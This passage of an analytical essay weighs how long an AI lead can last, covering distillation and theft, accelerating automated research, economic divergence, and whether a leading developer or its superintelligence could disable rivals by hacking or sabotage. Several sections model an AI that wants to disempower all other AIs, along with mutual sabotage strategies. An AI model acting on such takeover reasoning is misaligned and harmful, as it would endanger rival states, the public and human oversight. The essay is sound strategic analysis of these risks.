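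Chinese AI capability can be divided into a homegrown part and a US-derived part. The homegrown part comes from domestic compute, talent and data. The US-derived part comes from smuggled compute, distillation, reinforcement learning environments that Chinese developers buy, espionage, returning staff, and Chinese researchers' use of American models in their work. The larger the US-derived part, the more an American slowdown should also slow China.

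How long the leader can halt could depend heavily on how much of the follower's progress comes from diffusion and how much from its own work. In the invented example with a 60-point gap, diffusion supplied eight of the follower's ten points a month, and the leader could halt for twelve months before the follower caught up. If diffusion had supplied only two of the ten, the leader could have halted for less than seven months.

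But a slowdown wouldn't cut off everything on the US-derived list. Smuggled chips keep working whatever American labs do, and Chinese developers could go on buying practice environments. American models would still help Chinese researchers, though they would improve more slowly. But distillation helps less as the student model approaches the teacher's ability. Theft might also help less, because there would be less new work to take and, Parrack adds, the labs would have time to improve their security.

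tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation because it plausibly has a large influence on Chinese capabilities and is relatively fixable. The first half of that fits the accusations against Moonshot and Zhipu, although the argument about RLVR suggests that the influence may be smaller than it looks. As for fixing it, Fedasiuk thinks a ban on distillation would be unenforceable, since any legitimate customer can turn a model's answers into training data. He would punish large-scale fraud instead. The labs have begun to act on their own account. The Fudan commentary cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google started to share information about distillation in the spring through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

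### What holds a follower back

Compute limits nearly every route. A follower needs chips to run experiments and to train on distilled data, and its supply of chips limits how many copies of a stolen model it can run. Anthropic regards chips rather than talent as the main constraint on Chinese developers. It cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans, which found that Huawei would produce only 4% as much total processing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

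Export controls are meant to preserve this advantage, but Chinese developers still get access to restricted chips. Anthropic cites American prosecutors' charges against three people over the diversion of $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, and a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted American chips in South-East Asian data centres. As of May, US law restricted the sale of chips but not their remote use, and a bill to change this had passed the House but not the Senate. The controls don't slow an American follower, which can buy the same chips as the leader.

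Tacit knowledge, the kind people learn by doing and rarely write down, has protected some technologies from imitation for decades. Arbel and Tokson give stealth aircraft and the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips as examples. They think AI leads are less secure, because those industries depend on factories and manufacturing skill, while AI methods spread through papers, products and people. Training a frontier model seems to fall somewhere in between, because the methods spread like software but the data centres take as much money and construction as heavy industry.

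Data holds followers back as well, particularly the practice problems and answer-checkers that RLVR needs. According to Anthropic, a former ByteDance researcher said that Chinese labs use distillation to avoid investing in their own data pipelines. A follower that lost access to American models would have to build or buy the data it now gets from them.

Restrictions on copying may already be slowing followers. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026), a Chinese commentary on why American models have pulled ahead again, says American companies are trying to reduce diffusion and force followers to rely on their own compute, data and training methods. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) also points to the crackdown on distillation, along with export controls and chip technology that is still maturing. The timing makes cause and effect hard to establish. 祁 acknowledges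 that Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from fourth place to twelfth on one index partly because the index switched to harder and more private tests.

A leader that earns its income by selling access to its best model loses sales if it keeps that model secret. If a developer kept a superintelligence for its own use, followers would have no outputs to distil and perhaps no public sign that superintelligence was possible. They would have to rely on their own research, on staff who left the leader to join them, or on theft. Only theft could close the gap almost immediately.

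## Does a lead grow or shrink once AI does the research?

AI that speeds up research can lengthen or shorten a lead, depending on how one measures the lead and who gets the faster research. If a follower makes the same accelerating progress six months later, it stays six months behind, but the gap in ability keeps growing. If research speeds up for everyone at once, the follower needs fewer months to reach the leader's current ability.

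### The same six months on an accelerating path

Gan models the takeoff as a curve. His capability index, F, is 0 when AI can automate machine learning engineering and 1 when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Research speeds up along the way for two reasons. More capable AI does better research, so the same compute yields progress ten times as fast at 1 as at 0. Compute also doubles every six months, and because Gan assumes that four times the compute only doubles the pace, research capacity doubles once a year. With t as the number of months since the leader passed 0,

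dF/dt = b × 2^(t/12) × 10^F

where b is the speed at the start. Gan chooses b (about 0.0123 a month) so that the whole path takes 18 months. Dividing by 10^F and integrating gives

F(t) = −log₁₀[1 − 0.492 × (2^(t/12) − 1)].

At 18 months the bracket equals 0.1, so F is 1, as it should be. If a follower retraces this path exactly six months later, then when the leader is at 0, the follower is at F(−6), slightly below the start of the scale.

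| Months since the leader passed 0 | Leader | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | −0.058 | 0.058 |
| 6 | 0.099 | 0.000 | 0.099 |
| 12 | 0.294 | 0.099 | 0.195 |
| 15 | 0.493 | 0.178 | 0.315 |
| 18 | 1.000 | 0.294 | 0.706 |

The follower stays six months behind the leader in calendar time in every row, but the gap between them grows twelvefold. More than half of that gap opens in the last three months, and by the end the leader is improving about seven times as fast as the follower.

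This curve is an illustration, not a forecast. Gan took the 18 months from the AI Futures Project's scenario and assumed the other figures. No one knows how much more an AI at 1 could do in the world than an AI at 0.29. But the curve does show that how far the follower has got depends heavily on the length of the lag. When the leader reaches 1, a follower is at 0.93 if it is one week behind, 0.60 if it is two months behind, and 0.21 if it is eight months behind. Current lags cover roughly that range.

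Gan's own follower takes a different path from the leader's. At the same date and level of capability, its research runs at only 13% of the leader's pace, but diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month. Stepping his equations forward a month at a time puts this follower at about 0.35 when the leader reaches 1. The leader passed 0.35 about five months earlier. Diffusion has therefore cut the lag in time from six months to five, but the capability gap has grown about elevenfold.

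### Kokotajlo's argument and his correction

Many people who expect a gradual, or "soft", takeoff doubt that any one project could get far ahead, because it would have to out-innovate the rest of the world combined. Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, tried to show that it wouldn't have to. He accepted Paul Christiano's picture of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He argued that at several points in the past 300 years, a power 30 years ahead of everyone else could have taken over the world, so at 10 to 100 times the speed, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough.

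He used a toy model to explain how a project might get such a lead. Several projects make discoveries, each at its own rate, and can either publish a discovery for everyone to use or hoard it. Since all the projects can use what is public, the one with the biggest hoard has the most to work with, even if the others together discover far more. It also adds to its hoard faster than the second-best project does, so its lead grows. The lead grows faster still if having more discoveries speeds up research.

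Kokotajlo thought hoarding discoveries was feasible because leaks and spying would speed up much less than research. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project but still built its bomb four years after the United States. Investors had also supported AI companies such as DeepMind for years without a profit. He put the chance that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage in such a takeoff at 30% or more.

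In his own sketch of events, leaks and sales cut the leader's lead from a year to six months, which he equated with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. But by his multiplier, six months should equal 5 to 50 years. It would reach his 30-year benchmark only if the world were moving at least 60 times as fast as it did then.

A few months after publishing the argument, he noticed a more basic mistake. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (January 2021), he compared projects to identical cars accelerating up a motorway ramp three seconds apart. If all projects hoard all their ideas, the distance between the cars grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If most discoveries are public, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars, so the distance grows only a little and the time between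 them shrinks dramatically.

Suppose the leader gains 10 ideas a month, one from its own work and nine from public research, while the follower gains only the nine public ones. If the leader is 270 ideas ahead, the follower needs 30 months to reach the leader's present position. Now suppose all research runs ten times as fast. After a year the leader is 390 ideas ahead, but the follower gains 90 a month and needs little more than four months to reach the leader's new position. The lead has grown by almost half measured in ideas, but shrunk by more than 85% measured in time.

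Kokotajlo concluded that his "original argument was wrong." If the leader makes only a small part of the general progress, he wrote, keeping a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff is almost as hard as stretching a lead from 3 to 30 years was in the 20th century. He still thought that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be enough for a decisive advantage, and that a single company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain one. A commenter objected that hoarding gets easier if research speeds up and spying doesn't. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but wasn't sure it would help enough.

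### Who gets the faster research?

Gan has an equation that fits both the ramp and the wind. Let the leader advance by v points a month, let the follower's own research add a points, and let diffusion close a share δ of the gap. If the gap is G, it changes by v − a − δG each month, so it settles where those terms cancel out:

G = (v − a)/δ.

Dividing by the leader's speed turns the gap into a calendar lag:

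lag = (1 − a/v)/δ.

The first row of this table is the earlier example of two invented developers with scores of 160 and 100.

| What speeds up | v | a | δ | Gap settles at | Lag settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 2 | 2/15 | 60 points | 6 months |
| The leader's research doubles | 20 | 2 | 2/15 | 135 points | 6.75 months |
| Both developers' own research doubles | 20 | 4 | 2/15 | 120 points | 6 months |
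| Public research adds 10 points to each | 20 | 12 | 2/15 | 60 points | 3 months |
| Own research and copying both double | 20 | 4 | 4/15 | 60 points | 3 months |

Even when only the leader gets faster, its lead in calendar time grows by just three weeks, although the gap more than doubles. The follower's lag halves in the last two rows, where the extra progress reaches it directly or copying speeds up along with research. To preserve its lead in calendar time, a leader therefore has to keep the speed-up private and prevent its rivals from copying faster.

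Copying that depends on people changing jobs or spying will probably stay slow, because a researcher still has to give notice and a spy still has to be hired. Other kinds of copying could become much faster, since an AI that can do research can also reproduce a rival's published method or turn the rival's outputs into training data.

Products may be the fastest way for the leader's advances to reach the follower. If the leader sells its best AI research assistant, the follower's staff can use it the same day and gain part of the leader's speedup. If the leader keeps each new model in-house for four months, the follower gets that help four months late. But hoarding costs money, which Kokotajlo's review lists as a reason why projects that sell their innovations might overtake one that hoards them. On the other side, the review notes that a project known to be in the lead attracts talent and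 investment more easily.

### How much faster has research become?

AI progress had already sped up before AI did much of the research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. This roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and reinforcement learning. One of the four measures Epoch AI checked, based on coding problems that allow only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, perhaps because developers hadn't trained for that setup. The speed-up wasn't limited to the leading developer, since DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months after OpenAI's.

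The best evidence that AI itself now speeds up research comes from a single company. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

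The main measurement of the acceleration is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

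Researchers' impressions and output counts are weaker evidence. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but added that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In July, METR (2026) cited self-reported productivity gains of around four times at Anthropic and around two times in its own survey, and warned that both reports recommend great caution. Even a true fourfold gain per researcher would not make the models improve four times as fast, because experiments also need compute.

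OpenAI has probably sped up too. The two companies' newest models were roughly level in November. If Anthropic had moved at twice its old pace for a year while OpenAI's pace stayed the same, Anthropic should now be well ahead, unless it started far behind.

If both companies are accelerating, neither is likely to pull far ahead of the other just because AI does more of its research, but a week's lead now represents more progress than it did a year ago.

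The acceleration's effect on the Chinese lag is harder to determine. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4. That would happen if the leader were accelerating more than its followers, but METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may instead have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. If the leader now moved at twice the old pace and a follower six months behind moved at 1.4 times the old pace, then after a year the gap would have grown from 6 to 13.2 months' worth of progress at the old pace, but the calendar lag would have grown only from 6 to 6.6 months. None of the published lag estimates is precise enough to detect so small a change in the lag. Even AISI's finding that the gap in cyberattack skills has stayed about the same in months is compatible with a growing gap in ability.

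Some of the knowledge behind the speed-up is evidently still private. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic must therefore think a rival could use what it has learned about speeding up research. So it has a reason to expect its lead to last as long as it keeps these secrets, and a follower has a strong reason to steal them.

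Outsiders also learn about the acceleration late. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, says that Anthropic publicly reported in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from the private version of the report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A government that relies on public statements to judge how fast a lead is growing may be some months out of date.

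### Could an economic lead feed itself?

A lead in AI might also last because it makes the leader rich. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for RAND, uses that phrase for a lead that reinforces itself until nothing the follower can realistically do will restore the balance. His model compares two economic blocs, so it fits a rival state better than a rival company. It tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it, and in hardware. For quality,

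yearly change in the quality gap = φ + λ × quality gap + β × deployment gap.

Here φ is the leader's temporary head start, and β is how much a bloc's AI improves through use. The important term is λ, which is negative if diffusion dominates, so that the gap closes by itself. If better AI speeds up the research on its successor, and the follower can't copy the results fast enough, λ is positive and the gap grows faster as it gets larger. At the ends of the range Sytsma considers, the gap would halve every 2.3 years or double every 1.4 years.

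A lead can also grow when λ is negative. Wider use improves the AI, and better AI leads to wider use. If this loop is stronger than the forces that close the two gaps, the lead grows without any recursive self-improvement. The leader can also spend its extra income on hardware, which lets it use more AI and earn more.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. Only 20 to 24% converged, and the share was nearly the same whether the initial lead was three months or two years. The length of the lead had more effect on how far apart the blocs ended up. When capital moved quickly, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 46% of runs with a three-month lead and 62% of runs with a two-year lead. In the other diverging runs, the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years.

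These shares depend on the range Sytsma chose for λ, so they are not real-world probabilities. He drew λ evenly from between −0.3 and 0.5, which made five eighths of all draws positive. Of the runs that ended with a hundredfold gap, 96% had a positive λ. He got the upper end of the range by assuming that automated research makes software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress matters for quality, and that a quarter of the leader's speed-up remains after diffusion. Nobody has measured that last fraction, which is the point in dispute. He also assumes that both blocs can rely on their AI to do what they want, which leaves out the problem of controlling it.

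Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) argues that once AI and robots can do all the work, a country's growth rate may rise with its size, because it can turn output into more workers. A larger country could then increase its relative lead, whereas today countries that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size. If two countries start with outputs of 100 and 50, and their growth rates are proportional to their outputs, the smaller will have reached only about 91 when the larger reaches 1,000.

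The essay goes through several objections, and each adds a condition:

- Countries trade, so the rest of the world could form a bloc and outgrow the leader. To prevent this, the leader needs more than half of world output. The United States has about a quarter, though Forethought thinks an AI lead could raise this to about 70%, by analogy with Britain's rise in the Industrial Revolution.
- No country is self-sufficient, least of all in computer chips. The leader must accept a temporary loss of output while it replaces foreign suppliers, or use the threat of leaving to get better terms.
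- Followers copy. The leader has to stop its own companies from selling abroad the very things that foreigners most want to buy.
- Members of a winning bloc might fear that some of them will later do the same to the others. Forethought suggests that they might go ahead anyway, for instance because they share an ideology. A single country has less to fear, since its government could stop any part of it from breaking away.

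Forethought finds the objection about copying the most convincing, and it seems the hardest to answer. If American AI firms compete for customers, they will sell their systems to German factories, and the new robots will be in Germany. Preventing that would take more coordination than the United States has now. Forethought thinks an alliance trying to outgrow authoritarian rivals might manage that coordination, as might a small group that had seized power. A country that got ahead might make its lead permanent by claiming the resources of the solar system.

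A single company would have less trouble with coordination but much more with time. In Forethought's example, the company has a monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of factories and machines, while the rest of the world has $400 trillion. If its machines double in number every month, it passes the rest of the world after nine months. With a follower only six months behind, they would have to double about every three weeks for the company to get there before losing its monopoly. Forethought estimated that the doubling time soon after AGI would be about a year. At that rate, $1 trillion would grow to $1.4 trillion in six months. According to a later note to the essay, faster doubling is more plausible if the company first goes through a rapid burst of software progress. But a rival one week behind would end the monopoly before the company finished its first new factory.

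## Could the first developer use its lead to stop the second?

A leader that can't outgrow its rivals in time might try to stop them by force. To keep exclusive control, it would have to disable the follower's programme before the follower finished its own superintelligence. The follower would still have its engineers and could rebuild, so the leader would have to keep watching it, and everyone else with enough chips, for as long as it wanted to remain the only developer with a superintelligence.

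To stop the second developer by force, the first would have to begin its attack before the second catches up. In that time, the superintelligence must devise a means of attack, factories must build any hardware the attack needs, and a government must decide to attack. A company that attacked a competitor in its own country would be committing a crime, so the question of force mainly concerns a rival state.

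### The argument from the Gulf War

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a short lead in superintelligence would bring military dominance. His main example is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, about as many troops and tanks as the American-led coalition, and plenty of time to dig in. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in technology such as guided weapons, early stealth aircraft and better tank sights.

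He expects superintelligence to do the work of billions of scientists and engineers, and so compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of one to three years could then give as large an advantage as the coalition's lead did. If the takeoff is very fast, he thinks a few months might be enough, since superhuman hacking alone might shut down a military with older technology.

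A century of progress in a decade is ten times the ordinary pace. At that pace, a developer would need to be two to three calendar years ahead to have a lead worth 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress, much as in Kokotajlo's argument about soft takeoffs. The best Chinese models are two to eight months behind, which would be worth roughly two to seven years. Military research would have to run 80 times as fast as usual for a three-month lead to be worth 20 years, and 240 times as fast for a one-month lead.

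The coalition also had its better weapons in service, and its forces had trained with them for years. A superintelligence a few months old would have designs for weapons, but somebody would still have to build them. And the victory in 1991 didn't give the coalition control of Iraq. Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another twelve years, and the bombing missed much of his nuclear weapons programme, which UN inspectors then had to find and dismantle.

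### Nuclear deterrents and hidden forces

Iraq had no nuclear weapons, but the most likely foreign follower has them. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would overcome nuclear weapons too. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, tiny drones could sabotage nuclear forces, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile.

Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace were sceptical when they discussed the question with Luisa Rodriguez on the 80,000 Hours podcast in November 2025. Lalwani explains that deterrence rests on second-strike capability, a state's ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating strike of its own. An attacker could try to remove that capability by destroying all the state's weapons at once, cutting the links between its leaders and their forces, or building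 missile defences good enough to stop any missiles that survived.

Submarines are very hard to find. The search area is tens of millions of square miles, seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI could combine faint signals from thousands of sensors, but the defender can jam those sensors or play recordings of submarines as decoys. The attacker also has to find every submarine. A single one may carry as many as 200 warheads, so one that escapes is probably enough to deny the attacker any meaningful victory.

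Mobile launchers on land look more vulnerable. Winter-Levy thinks the United States already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can process, and finding a launcher in them is the sort of task AI does well. But the countermeasures are cheap, and a state doesn't need advanced AI to put netting over roads, build dummy launchers or drive the real ones faster.

An attack on command networks may be the most plausible route, because even a deep bunker depends on digital links to the weapons. But the attacker can't test it on the real target. Lalwani asks whether a president who was told that an AI had located every Chinese nuclear weapon would believe it and risk the country on it.

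How much time the follower has to respond depends partly on what it can see. It may not notice if the leader's AI gets much better at reading intelligence that the leader already collects. If the leader fills the ocean with sensors or builds a huge missile shield, the follower will see this and respond. Winter-Levy accepts that very fast AI progress could create dangerous periods before states adapt. He expects armed forces to change much more slowly than the technology, since they would have to test the new systems, rewrite their plans and rehearse thousands of steps.

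These arguments are strong against a plan to disarm a nuclear power within a few months, but weaker against a plan to halt its AI programme, because that doesn't require finding its submarines. According to Winter-Levy, nuclear weapons limit how far anyone can coerce a state over its core interests, such as its territory or the survival of its regime. A government that expected permanent subordination if it lost the race would probably count its AI programme among those interests, so bombing its data centres would be extremely dangerous. Hidden sabotage is less likely to provoke retaliation, because the victim may not know who attacked it, or even that anyone did.

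### A model of attack and defence

In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether one superintelligence or several will shape the future. They imagine that the first powerful AI wants to disable all others before they can interfere with its plans. Each AI goes through a takeoff of the same length and can then plan an attack or a defence. An attack permanently disempowers any rival that hasn't finished its defence.

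Let A be the time it takes to develop an attack, D the time it takes to develop a defence, and L the defender's lag. Counting from the start of the leader's takeoff,

earliest attack = takeoff + A

earliest defence = L + takeoff + D.

The length of the takeoff cancels out, so the attack succeeds if

A < L + D.

The first developer can win even if its attack takes longer to prepare than the second developer's defence, because it starts earlier. The extra time can be as long as the lag between the two developers. If the lag were three months, for example, the attack could take up to three months longer to prepare than the defence.

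| Means of attack | A (months) | D (months) | Lag of 1 month | Lag of 3 months | Lag of 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking the rival's data centres | 1 | 1 | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| A few new weapons | 6 | 4 | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| A large force of drones | 18 | 9 | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Sensors across the oceans | 36 | 12 | Fails | Fails | Fails |

If an attack takes less time than a defence, the leader doesn't need a lag. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think this may be true of hacking when both sides put little effort into it. If the attacker and the defender each find one flaw in the defender's software, they have probably found different ones, so the attacker gets in. With enough effort, the defender can find and fix nearly all the flaws, which gives the defender the advantage. A state that expects its rival to have a superintelligence would presumably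 make that effort.

In one of their examples, the lag is most likely months, while the attack and defence times are days. They give 92% to the cases in which the attack is certain to succeed because either the lag or the defence time exceeds the attack time. But the leader's chance can change quickly with the lag. In another example, the lag is 15, the attack time 30 and the defence time 3, presumably in days, and the leader's chance is about 0.3%. If the lag were 30 days and the uncertainty stayed the same, the chance would be about 75%. With a lag of three months, success would be practically certain.

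The model assumes that the follower can't begin its defence until its own AI has gone through takeoff. That is wrong for nuclear deterrence, since the submarines are already at sea. Decoys and netting don't have to wait for an AI either, so the follower can start on them when it notices what the leader is doing. If it notices the ocean sensors after three months and needs twelve more to respond, it is ready after fifteen months, while the leader needs 36. In that case, it doesn't matter how far behind the follower's AI is.

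Another simplification in the model puts the leader at a disadvantage, because success depends only on who is ready first, regardless of how capable each side is at that moment. Bostrom thought relative capability mattered, because a six-month lead can become a huge gap in ability once a takeoff speeds up. A defence that took the follower months to prepare might then fail to stop the leader. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that the shape of the takeoff would matter if the odds depended on relative capability.

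#### Whether the leader would attack

A leader that can attack may still decide not to. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore add the value the leader puts on each outcome. If it values victory at W, a failed attack at F and leaving the rival alone at S, it should attack when its chance of success is greater than

(S − F) / (W − F).

Suppose the leader values victory at 1 and leaving the rival alone at 0.5. If a failed attack would bring nuclear retaliation, valued at −9, the leader needs to be 95% sure of success before attacking. If the attack is a covert hack and failure is valued at perhaps 0.4, a 17% chance of success is enough. A leader with a short lead is therefore most likely to use an attack that it has time to prepare and that would leave it only slightly worse off if it failed.

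More rivals make an attack less attractive, because the leader has to beat each one's defence. Doubt about who is ahead also discourages an attack, because an AI that might be second has more reason to defend itself. A superior rival could strike while the AI was still preparing its own attack. Anthropic and OpenAI both keep stronger models in-house than they release, so neither a company nor its government can be sure who is ahead.

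The attackers in this model are AIs acting on their own. A human government would be slower because it has to deliberate. Any time it spends making its superintelligence trustworthy also adds to A.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on July 16, 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on August 29, 1949. For just over 49 months, the United States alone had the most powerful weapon ever made, while its main rival worked hard to build one. That lead was several times the longest measured in AI.

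At first the American nuclear monopoly gave the United States little military advantage. Even in 1948 it had fewer than 100 bombs, most with a yield of around 20 kilotons, and the slow bombers carrying them would have had to get past the new jet fighters. It couldn't produce bombs in large numbers until about 1950. It is doubtful that the early arsenal could have crippled the Soviet economy, and the Soviet army in Europe could have retaliated against American allies without nuclear weapons.

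American officials first tried an agreement. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international authority, and the United States would have given up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union rejected it. Others wanted to use force before the Soviets built a bomb. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) mention that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned against nuclear weapons, called for preventive strikes on the Soviet Union.

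The US government never ordered a pre-emptive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. Winter-Levy says that American leaders didn't think the public would tolerate one, and that they didn't want another war or to look like the aggressor. They also thought they had more time than they did. In 1948, the CIA's best guess was that the first Soviet bomb would come in mid-1953.

The Soviet test didn't immediately end the American advantage, because the Soviet Union still had only a handful of bombs when American production took off. If the United States could ever have won a nuclear war with acceptable losses, it was probably in those few years, but it didn't start one. In terms of the formula, the leader's chance of success had gone up, but the leader still valued leaving the rival alone more than attacking.

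Unlike a nuclear bomb, a superintelligence could help design its successor and speed up all other research. Copying it would require only chips to run the copies, not a factory, which would shorten the years between invention and use, at least for software attacks. A leader that could quietly ruin a rival's training runs would also have fewer moral and political reasons to hold back than the leader had in the 1940s, when the choice was between mass killing and doing nothing.

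Other differences favour the follower. The Soviet Union had no nuclear deterrent in 1945, but China has one now. China's lag in AI is also months rather than years. On balance, the American nuclear monopoly is good evidence that a leader may not use a great advantage even when its rival is about to catch up, but weaker evidence about what a leader could do with secret sabotage.

### Sabotage by the follower

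The follower can use sabotage too, and it has a strong reason to do so before the leader finishes. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that no major power would do nothing while a rival gained a monopoly on superintelligence. If the rival kept control of its AI, it could dominate everyone else, and if it lost control, everyone would be in danger. Other states would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and think it is already the default.

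A state might escalate from secretly interfering with a rival's training runs to open cyberattacks, then to missile strikes on data centres, and finally to threats against things that have nothing to do with AI. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is meant to stop a project before it succeeds, whereas mutual assured destruction threatens revenge after an attack. MAIM can therefore work even if the victim never learns who was responsible.

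An AI project is an easy target for a state. Its data centres are hard to put underground because they are large and give off a lot of heat. Hendrycks and Khoja also point to the labs' weak security and to fragile chip supply chains. A leader could harden its facilities, but that takes years, and a lead of a few months would be gone before the work was finished.

*Superintelligence Strategy* also proposes ways to make the arrangement more stable. States would build data centres away from cities, say in advance which projects they regard as threatening, and accept inspections. The clearest red line is an intelligence recursion, the paper's term for many AIs doing AI research with no human involvement.

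#### Can a rival see the red line?

*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists seven conditions for successful deterrence and finds that MAIM has trouble meeting most of them. One condition is that a rival must be able to tell when a developer crosses the line. This is difficult because research is automated gradually, so a developer can always take one more small step without an obvious breach, and because the same model that writes ordinary software can also do AI research. A state could demand inspections under threat of sabotage, but MIRI calls this circular if the state needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

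Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) makes a similar objection. MAIM depends on states watching each other's progress, which he thinks is harder than its authors admit. David Abecassis, another critic, worries that a recursion could finish within days or weeks, before anyone could respond.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, according to most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has tried to find out. They say that bad intelligence and sudden breakthroughs make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM.

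That last point is fair, but it doesn't help a state decide when to strike. Even METR, with Anthropic's internal data, could give only a wide range for the company's acceleration. A foreign intelligence service would usually have much less to go on. The state of a power grid is also easier to judge, because everyone can see an outage.

#### Would sabotage stop the project?

MIRI thinks sabotage would delay a project but not stop it. Developers can restore a damaged model from a saved version. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, probably hit only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In simulated AI races, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, and both kept developing AI at a slower pace. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Mowshowitz also questions what a few months of disruption would achieve.

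A delay of a few months could decide whether the leader gets exclusive control. If a follower is three months behind and sets the leader back by three months, it catches up, and the leader loses its chance to act alone. The leader will also delay the follower if it can, so the gap could instead stay the same or grow. But only the leader has a lead to lose, and delays on both sides give other developers time to catch up.

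The threat of delay is less convincing when the aim is to deter a state from trying at all. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND point out that a state that gives up its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is destroyed. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a government and sabotage would stop the project nine times out of ten. The government could still expect to gain 10 by trying, so it should give up only if the attempt itself costs more than that. MIRI concludes that the threats would have to extend to other targets, where the danger of escalation is much greater. It would prefer to draw the line earlier, at advanced chip factories or large concentrations of computing power, which are easier to watch.

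Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a state that races anyway. The state has to spend money and time on protection, which leaves less for research, and it may choose safer methods if the riskiest ones are most likely to provoke an attack.

#### Would anyone carry out the threat?

Mowshowitz doubts that MAIM is the default. Each side would have to believe that superintelligence is coming, that its rival believes this too, and that the rival would really strike. States have seldom attacked to prevent a future threat, even when it might have made strategic sense. North Korea built nuclear weapons because it correctly bet that nobody would go far enough to stop it, and a nuclear bomb is much easier to recognise than a superintelligence in development. He thinks a real threat could still fail because the leading side doesn't believe it.

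Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, is also sceptical. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, he and Oscar Delaney question whether either country could gain a decisive advantage when the two are only months apart, and whether governments have the foresight to take drastic action. The reply to the first doubt is that a recursion could turn a small lead into a very large one. The reply to the second is that intelligence agencies and cyber commands routinely prepare to disrupt their rivals' technology without needing a theory of superintelligence.

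The critics are probably right that nobody can rely on MAIM to prevent superintelligence. But even unreliable deterrence could threaten a leader that wants exclusive control, because the leader needs months without serious interference. Its rival has strong reasons to interfere and may already have access to its network.

### A follower in the same country

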